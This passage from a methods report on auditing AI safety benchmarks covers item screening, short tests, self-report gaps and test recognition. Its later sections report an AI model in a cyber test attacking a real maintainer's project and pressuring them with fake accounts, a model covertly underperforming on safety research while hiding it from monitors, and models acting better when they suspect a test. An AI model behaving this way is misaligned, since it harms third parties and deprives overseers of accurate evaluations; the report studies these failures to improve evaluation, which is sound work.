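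This would reduce the trait's share of the variation in total log-odds from 41% to 20%. The usual statistics would still make it look like an improvement, because the average correlation between items would double from about 0.22 to 0.44.

Even if the heuristic varied only as much as the trait, the opposed items would have a correlation of about 0.12 with the rest of the test. Test developers often drop items below 0.2, so they could still drop these.

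Screening can also retain faulty items. Suppose someone records the wrong answer as the rewarded one for an opposed item, which reverses its log-odds to h − θ. The item's covariance with the total becomes +140, so it looks sound.

A fairer total would give each opposed item four times the weight of a congruent one. The heuristic then cancels, leaving 80(θ + h) + 80(θ − h) = 160θ, and the covariances separate sound items from faulty ones:

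| Item | Covariance with ordinary total | Covariance with balanced total |
|---|---|---|
| Congruent, correct key | 340 | 160 |
| Opposed, correct key | −140 | 160 |
| Congruent, reversed key | −340 | −160 |
| Opposed, reversed key | 140 | −160 |

The weighted test is about as precise as one with 64 equally weighted items, compared with 100 before weighting and 40 if the auditor instead balanced the test by discarding 60 congruent items. The weights are right only if the heuristic's effect is equally strong on both kinds of item. An auditor who doubts this can compare each item only with others of its own kind, which also reveals reversed keys.

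Land and Bikel's method could fail in the same way. It first estimates ability from items that correlate above 0.2 with the rest of their set, which in this example are the congruent ones. Models with a strong habit would look highly able but fail the opposed items, which would make those items look mislabeled. Land and Bikel describe a related failure, in which weak models guess and strong ones agree on a plausible wrong answer. They conclude that a reviewer should check flagged items and that their labels should not be changed automatically.

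### What short tests achieve

Item statistics can also shorten a test. Under the two-parameter formula, an item's Fisher information, which measures how much a response reveals about θ, is

I = a²P(1 − P)

An item gives the most information about a model when the model has an even chance of passing it. At that point, an item with a discrimination of 2 gives as much information as 16 items with a discrimination of 0.5. An adaptive test gives the model the item that is most informative at its current estimated trait level, updates the estimate and repeats. A fixed short test gives every model the same selected items.

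Spagliardi and colleagues tried both on six safety benchmarks. They selected items using some of the models, then measured how well the short test reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of ten others. The table shows average rank correlations over 70 to 100 random divisions of the models, with one of their fixed methods:

| Benchmark | Items used | Adaptive | Fixed | Random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
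| AIR-Bench | 6 of 5,694 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 51 of 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 20 of 100 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 78 of 1,273 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 17 of 400 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | Over 3,000 of 11,435 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Six items were enough to rank models on AIR-Bench in nearly the same order as the full benchmark. On HarmBench, random items did as well as selected ones, and on SafetyBench the random items did much better. Only 19 of the 29 models with SafetyBench results were left for estimating the properties of more than 11,000 items, which may have contributed to the failure. Jiang and colleagues found in simulations that fitting methods able to handle large benchmarks can give unreliable item estimates and rankings when there are few models.

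Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a fixed 25-item test for each of their three factors. On models not used to select the items, the tests' rankings correlated with the full rankings at 0.94 for refusal strictness, 0.83 for truthfulness and 0.89 for contextual harm. Random sets of 25 items reached 0.90, 0.67 and 0.87, so careful selection helped substantially only for truthfulness.

Their adaptive tests did well when very short. With about ten items, they estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. But by 50 items, random selection matched or beat adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks. An auditor who can run 50 items may do better to sample at random within the congruent and opposed groups. That still avoids most of the testing, and the mix of items doesn't depend on the statistics.

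In its BenchMIRT study, Ai2 kept the questions that best separated stronger from weaker models, while covering a range of difficulties. Models' relative performance on safety or reasoning was usually much the same with a tenth of the questions as with the full set, and keeping half often gave a closer match. Ai2 selected these questions from the same 16 benchmarks it had used to fit the method, so the result doesn't show how well the subsets would work for newer models.

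### Why a short test inherits the full test's bias

These studies mostly count a short test as successful if it agrees with the longer one. In the example with 80 congruent and 20 opposed items, the full score already mixes trait and heuristic. Ignoring random noise, the possible short tests would perform as follows:

| Short test | Correlation with full score | Correlation with the trait |
|---|---|---|
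| Congruent items only | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Equal numbers of each kind | 0.64 | 1.00 |

An auditor who required a correlation of 0.90 with the full score would accept the first test and reject the second. Selecting items by information also favors the first, because software that fits a single dimension to the full test would give the opposed items almost no discrimination, and therefore almost no information.

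A combined score can be easy to estimate from a few items and still be a poor measure. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to reproduce seven combined scores from 25 adaptively chosen items. A plain average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard was hard to recover, with a rank correlation of 0.79. When they reversed OR-Bench-Hard so that all three benchmarks rewarded strictness, the correlation rose to 0.96, the highest of the seven. They rightly warn that an efficient estimate of an incoherent score is still incoherent, but a model that refuses everything would rank first on the score that was easiest to recover.

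A better selection rule would require precision on both the trait and the heuristic. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Efficiency*, a chapter on test design, describes D-optimal selection, which minimizes the joint uncertainty about several quantities. If all items are equally informative and have the weights used above, this means maximizing the product of the numbers of congruent and opposed items. For a 20-item test, the product is 0 with no opposed items, 64 with four and 100 with ten, so an even split is optimal under this rule. E-optimal selection, which maximizes precision on whatever the test measures worst, gives the same split here.

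Evaluators can also judge the short test against an outside criterion instead of the full score. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Benchmarks?* that capability items selected with item response theory ranked 12 models more consistently with human preferences. Using an outside criterion is sound, but preference would be a poor one for refusal, because a user may well prefer the model that answers a harmful request.

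### Rescoring with and without suspect items

Before changing the test, the auditor should find out how much the suspect items matter to its conclusions. This requires only the existing response matrix. Suppose there are ten suspect items in a test of 100:

| Model | Passes on 90 other items | Passes on 10 suspect items | Score on all items | Score without suspect items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 | 3 | 84% | 90% |
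| B | 76 | 9 | 85% | 84% |
| C | 70 | 5 | 75% | 78% |

Removing the suspect items puts A ahead of B and changes the gap between them by nearly seven points. To judge whether that is unusual, the auditor can remove ten items at random many times. If A and B gave different results on 29 of the 100 items, a random removal would typically change the gap by about two points, so the suspect items affect this comparison far more than most sets of ten. The fairer score still depends on why the items are suspect. If a judge misread A's refusals, the auditor should correct those scores. If the items show that A helps with cybercrime, the auditor should keep them.

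A few faulty questions can change rankings substantially when models have similar scores. The earlier review faulted only about 9% of GSM8K's questions, yet Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place after the benchmark was revised.

A rank correlation alone can miss such changes. If one of 50 models moves up ten places and the ten it passes each move down one, the correlation between the old and new rankings is still 0.995. The auditor should report the largest changes in score and rank, the change in the gap between developers, and the share of congruent items before and after. If the auditor has also repaired or reweighted items, each version needs its own set of scores.

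### Preventing a favorable selection

People who choose which items to keep after seeing the results can steer the score. Suppose a developer's model passes 80 of 100 items. If the developer finds plausible reasons to call ten of the 20 failures faulty and drops them, the score rises to 89% without any change in the model. Even a rule that looks neutral can favor one model over another. In the earlier example of two models, one with the trait and one with only a keyword habit, deleting the opposed items from a test with 80% congruent items raises the second model's score from 64% to 73%, the same as the first model's.

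Ai2 warns that someone could use its estimates to remove the most informative safety questions and leave a test that an unsafe model would pass. It notes that existing tools make this possible and considers the added transparency worth the risk.

The safeguard is to fix the rules in advance and select items on separate models:

1. Before scoring the models to be compared, write down which faults justify each remedy and the minimum share of opposed items that must remain.
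2. Choose items using models from one set of developers, and reserve the other developers' models for the reported results.
3. Ask reviewers to judge suspect items mixed with ordinary ones, without showing them which models failed.
4. Fix the final item list before scoring the reserved models.
5. Publish the scores on both the original and revised tests, with the removed items and the reasons for removing them.

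Using separate models prevents the auditor from tailoring the test to the models being compared, but it doesn't correct a bad rule. If the separate models vary in the heuristic as much as the compared models do, a rule that drops negatively correlated items will delete the same opposed items, even if the auditor wrote the rule in advance. The first step therefore includes a minimum share of opposed items.

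Evaluators should publish each model's response to each item. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluation can't become a rigorous science without item-level data. With that data, a skeptical reader can restore the deleted items and recalculate every score.

Items dropped because their labeled answer is wrong can still help detect whether a model has learned the test. Land and Bikel found that one model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the labels their method had flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have trained on the benchmark's data, or its developer may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. Land and Bikel say they can't tell from the responses alone which explanation is correct, but either would be a reason to distrust the model's score.

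## Checking the score against behavior outside the test

Suppose an auditor has a refusal test with equal numbers of congruent and opposed items. Two judges agree on the scoring, one dimension fits the responses, and no item shows differential item functioning (DIF). A model scores 95%. That score may still be a poor guide to how the model behaves in actual use, because all of this evidence comes from the test. If something about being in a test affects every response, better items won't remove that effect.

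The auditor therefore needs evidence from outside the test. They can measure the same trait by another method and see whether the two measures agree, which psychologists call a convergent check. They can run a predictive check, using the score to forecast results on tasks that weren't used to produce it. Or they can observe the model doing realistic work.

### Self-descriptions and rated behavior

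Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, checked whether questionnaire answers match behavior in models from 17 developers. Earlier research had found that they don't, but it used human personality inventories, so the mismatch might have come from the questions. Contreras instead wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers nobody requested, and gave each model every item 30 times.

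The questionnaire was very good by the usual internal standards. Its five factors reappeared when Contreras split the data in half, and each had a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93.

To measure behavior, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user prompts that left room for the five tendencies and collected 2,500 responses. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of them, and three language models acting as judges rated them all. The table shows how strongly the measures correlated across the 25 models:

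| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judges broadly agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves matched neither group's ratings. Guardedness, which includes refusing ambiguous requests, is the factor closest to a refusal trait. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above average.

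Noisy ratings can't explain the guardedness result. When one measure is almost perfectly reliable, its expected correlation with another is at most roughly the square root of the other's reliability. The human ratings of guardedness had a reliability of 0.62, so a perfect questionnaire could have reached a correlation of about 0.78. For verbosity the limit was only about 0.56, so the observed 0.40 is fairly good. But with 25 models, its confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70, so even this one apparent success is uncertain. The average across all five factors is more precise, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18.

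Self-reports of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with language-model judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's, so an auditor who used only language-model judges would have drawn a different conclusion. Models may share a standard for how a good assistant sounds, which would affect both their self-reports and their ratings of other models. The difference between the two correlations is barely significant (p = 0.04, uncorrected for multiple tests), and Contreras treats it as suggestive, but it is still a reason to include human raters in a convergent check.

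An easier check, which an auditor can run before collecting any behavioral data, is to test for the same tendency in a different question format. Some of the items described a scenario and offered four possible actions, while others were statements to agree or disagree with. The models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated even when the items targeted the same tendency (the average correlation was −0.07).

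The outside measure also needs checking, because a disagreement between it and the test score doesn't by itself show which is wrong. Contreras tried counting refusal phrases as an objective measure of guardedness but stopped using the count, which was lower for models that people rated as more guarded (−0.42).

### From answers to actions

The self-report gap applies to tests in which a model says what it would do in a hypothetical situation. It doesn't apply directly to most refusal tests, which record what the model does when given a harmful request.

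Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that questionnaires can't support broad claims about safety. Such claims rest on two assumptions: that a model's answers match its behavior once a scaffold turns it into an agent, and that this behavior carries over from one real situation to another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young focus on the first assumption, which they consider neglected.

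One paper gives the example of a model working inside an AI company. In a questionnaire, the model reads that a retrained version will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and it is asked whether it will. A real agent would come across the news in an email, among lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a list of files. Nobody would tell it that the news was important or that copying itself was an option. It would also act over many steps and respond to the results, using a scaffold that supplied memory and encouraged planning. The questionnaire and the real situation differ in what the model receives, what it can do, how long the interaction lasts and how the model processes information.

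They also cite experiments in which models refused harmful requests in a chat but carried them out as agents. In another experiment, standard training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. They call this evidence preliminary and the underlying question open.

A defender of questionnaires can reply that a test needn't resemble the behavior it predicts. A good extraversion questionnaire predicts sociable behavior, even though answering a question about parties is nothing like going to one. The cited experiments also mostly concern how often models misbehave, not which models misbehave most. Suppose three models refuse 95%, 85% and 75% of harmful requests in a chat and 65%, 55% and 45% as agents. The chat test overstates each model's refusal rate as an agent by 30 points, but it ranks the models correctly, and an auditor who knew the usual drop could correct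 for it.

This reply fails if the models' ranking also changes. Contreras's correlations, which compare rankings, are close to zero. Wang and colleagues likewise found almost no correlation between recognizing safe conduct in records of agents' actions and refusing harmful tasks as an agent. But neither study compared refusals in a chat with refusals by agents built on the same models, which is the comparison an auditor of refusal most needs. The critique is therefore a good reason to demand evidence from anyone who applies a questionnaire score to agents, but it doesn't show that such evidence could never exist.

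Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept this. They allow that questionnaires may be valid for narrow risks confined to chats, and that someone might one day validate them for agents. They suggest trying a test on "model organisms", which are models that researchers have trained to have a known disposition. If the test often misses a dangerous disposition in models known to have it, the test isn't measuring that disposition. The auditor should also include models without the disposition, since a test that failed every model would catch all the dangerous ones without distinguishing them from the rest.

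Model organisms can also show whether a test confuses a trait with a heuristic. Kim and Kim's two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one trained with stock refusal phrases and the other with explanations only, could serve as a rough trial. A refusal test that gives both versions similar scores misses the large difference in how they treat harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Model organisms are less informative about a model that hides its disposition from testers, unless researchers have trained the organism to hide it too.

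### Predicting results on new tasks

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues offer more encouraging evidence. They first checked whether their propensity estimates changed when the propensity itself changed. For most combinations of model and propensity, the estimate correlated at 0.9 or higher with the level specified in the system prompt. Borsboom and colleagues require this kind of causal link for a test to be valid. There were exceptions, such as a correlation of 0.12 for one model on introversion, which could mean that the model did not follow the prompts or that the test items did not detect the change.

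They then tried to predict which questions each model would answer correctly, on material they hadn't used to estimate propensities. One predictor used only ratings of the abilities each question required, on 18 scales. Another also used ratings of the propensities each question demanded. They scored the predictors by AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher chance of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong answer. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

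The first set contained 360 questions about short passages, and half of the questions couldn't be answered from the passage. A model that tends to answer without knowing should do badly on that half. Adding ratings for this single tendency raised the average AUROC from 0.676 to 0.694.

The researchers also used six existing benchmarks, including law school and civil service exams, that weren't designed to measure propensities. On benchmarks the predictor hadn't been trained on, the propensity ratings raised AUROC by 0.019 on average, with gains for 10 of 12 models (p = 0.007). When it had been trained on other questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be chance. The ratings therefore helped more on unfamiliar benchmarks, where auditors need them most, but the gain was small even there.

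Romero-Alvarado and colleagues say their results show that propensities estimated on one benchmark predict behavior on held-out tasks. The experiment supports a slightly weaker conclusion, because the added ratings describe the questions, not the models. The predictor learned, separately for each model, whether the model tends to do well or badly on questions that demand certain propensities, but it never received the model's estimated propensities.

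A more direct test would compare the estimate's predictions with the model's results on new items. Suppose a model's estimated color preference is 1.5, and a new item has limits of −1 and 1. With a = 1, the two-sided formula predicts a 23% chance of success. If the model succeeds on roughly 23% of such items, the result supports the estimate. The outcome should also resemble the conduct that the auditor cares about, and success on exam questions is quite different from refusing to cause harm.

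The item battery that Romero and colleagues released in October 2026 makes such tests easier to run. It extends the method from four propensities to 28, with 8,376 items. So far, they have checked only whether a second language model could recover the intended limits of items written by the first. Both limits matched exactly for 30.5% of items and were within one level for 83.2%. Agreement was weaker for some propensities, such as universalism (concern for the welfare of all people and nature), where only 54.4% of items came within one level.

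Agreement between two models from one developer shows that the rubrics are reasonably clear, but it is not evidence that the scores predict behavior. Romero and colleagues did not estimate any system's propensities, and they say the quality of the rubrics will depend on how well the rubrics predict and explain behavior in later research.

### When the model recognizes the test

Some models behave more carefully when they suspect they are being tested. This can be treated as a heuristic that is congruent with every item, because the suspicion always makes the rewarded answer more likely. The log-odds of passing become a(θ − b) + h on every item, where h is the effect of the suspicion. As with any heuristic that affects all items equally, we can't separate h from the trait θ using the response matrix.

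Suppose a model refuses 95% of the harmful requests it identifies as possible tests and 80% of the others. If it identifies 60% of the test items this way, it scores 89%. If it identifies only 5% of harmful requests in deployment this way, it refuses about 81% of them. The test then overstates the model's refusal rate in deployment by about eight points, even if the judge scores every response correctly.

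Pairing harmful requests with harmless ones doesn't rule out that a model behaves well only because it recognizes a safety test, since it may also recognize that the evaluator wants it to answer the harmless ones. Ruling this out requires a situation that the model takes to be real.

An auditor who compared the responses in which a model's reasoning mentions a test with those in which it doesn't would overestimate the effect of suspicion, because a crude request for bomb-making instructions is both more likely to look like a test and easier to refuse. Some models may also suspect a test without mentioning it.

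Making tests more realistic is a better approach. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI lab. The models couldn't reliably tell the setting from records of real use, and the researchers found no confirmed sabotage. A good result under those conditions is much more informative than the same result on a test that models easily recognize.

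### A cybersecurity test replayed

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs it took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

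The follow-up investigation included an unusually direct comparison of a model's answers with its actions. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the model from the moment before it submitted the code, this time with simulated tools and no internet access. They edited the summary of its earlier work to add up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it directly about the situation.

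With about four pieces of evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

A test made up of such questions would have scored Mythos 5 highly on respecting the limits of its task. The questions measured whether it could judge that the attack was wrong, but only the replay measured whether it acted on that judgment. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they had too little information about the training to check.

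Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

Test recognition complicates these results because it could make an attack more or less likely. Mythos 5 often justified an attack by stating that its target was simulated, often on weak evidence. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding tool, although a human who uses such tools would have the same file. When it suspected an alignment test, however, it generally did not attack. An auditor who recorded only whether a model mentioned being tested would combine two beliefs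 that have opposite effects.

Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but Järviniemi and colleagues think that part of this apparent improvement in alignment may come from its greater suspicion of alignment tests. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it recognized the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

They advise evaluators to treat misbehavior as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. In the July incident, the model described real people as simulated, so a model's stated belief that it is in a simulation doesn't guarantee that it would behave better in reality. Good behavior deserves less weight when a model suspects an alignment test, because the suspicion may have caused the good behavior.

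### One task under two framings

An auditor can measure the effect of context by giving one model the same task under two descriptions. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI did this with matched coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research. It didn't disclose that it was doing worse work.

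This is a DIF test in which both groups are runs of the same model. The model's lasting tendencies and abilities are the same in both groups, so the comparison needs no matching score or anchor items. It also reveals a shift that affects all items equally, which ordinary DIF tests can't detect. In OpenAI's comparison, the odds of completing a graded item were about 1.7 times as high under the capabilities description.

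The description might also make a task harder, for instance by adding requirements. But OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap on the matched tasks, so the safety versions probably weren't harder. OpenAI found that the later model's gap was associated with its ethical doubts about the work and grew during reinforcement learning, but couldn't identify the exact cause.

To run such a test, the auditor should give the model each task once under each description, in separate sessions. Tasks with the same result both times give no evidence about the direction of the effect. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, the model passes 14 only under description A and four only under description B. If the description made no difference, each of these 18 tasks would be equally likely to be passed only under A or only under B, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time.

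A gap as small as OpenAI's takes more data to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 16%, an auditor would need about 490 independent results under each description. Pairing the tasks can reduce this number, but several graded items from one task provide less information than the same number of separate tasks.

The auditor can use the same design to estimate h, the effect of test recognition, by keeping the request constant and changing only the cues that suggest a test, such as a tidy, artificial setting. If a model refuses 95% of harmful requests with the cues and 80% without them, the estimate of h is the difference in log-odds, about 1.6. This estimate will be too low if removing the cues doesn't fully eliminate test recognition.

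The scoring has to distinguish open refusal from quietly doing poor work. OpenAI says that for many of its safety tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, an open refusal would arguably have been the right response. The model was at fault for hiding its underperformance, which OpenAI's monitors mostly missed. An auditor who checked only the model's own account would probably have missed it too.

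### Response patterns that don't fit

When a second framing isn't available, the auditor can examine the pattern of a model's responses. Person-fit statistics show how improbable one model's pattern is at its estimated trait level. A common one, l_z, starts from the log-likelihood l, which is the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities that the response formula gave to the model's actual responses:

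l_z = (l − expected l) / standard deviation of l

Suppose a test has five easy items, which a model at a certain trait level passes 90% of the time, and five hard ones, which it passes 10% of the time. Two models each pass five items:

| Model | Easy items passed | Hard items passed | l | l_z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | −1.1 | 1.1 |
| B | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | −9.8 | −3.2 |

If all the items have equal discrimination, the models get the same trait estimate. But B failed two items it should have passed and passed two it should have failed, so its l_z is very low. In human exams, this pattern can indicate cheating or carelessness. In an audit, it might mean the model behaved differently on some items, for example because only those looked like a test.

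Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested person-fit on models whose behavior they had deliberately altered, using a cutoff that also flags 10% of ordinary models. It detected at least 90% of the changes that affected only some items, but only about a third of those that affected every item. A model that becomes more cautious on every item looks like an ordinary model with a higher trait level, so its response pattern may not be unusual.

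Uniform changes do alter the trait estimate, so comparing a model's estimate with its previous one can reveal them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caught 84% of uniform changes this way, using a 40-item test. The two checks together caught at least 94% of each kind of change. The researchers didn't test models trained to evade such checks, and these rates may not hold for those models.

Before attributing a shift to the model's behavior, the auditor should check that the hosting service still provides the same model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared responses to 500 selected items with saved responses and correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models.

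A flag justifies investigating a model but doesn't establish that the model has changed selectively. If two of 100 models have changed selectively, a check that catches 90% of them and flags 10% of the rest will produce about 12 flags, about ten of them false. A faulty judge can also create an odd pattern. If most models in the pool rely on keywords to recognize harm, the formula will treat their responses as normal and could flag a model that recognizes harm without relying on keywords.

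Earlier scores also come from tests, so comparing against them can miss a model that has always been more careful when it suspects a test. If the model suspects one on every item, its response pattern will look ordinary, and person-fit will miss it too. The auditor would then have to compare framings or observe the model in work it believes is real.
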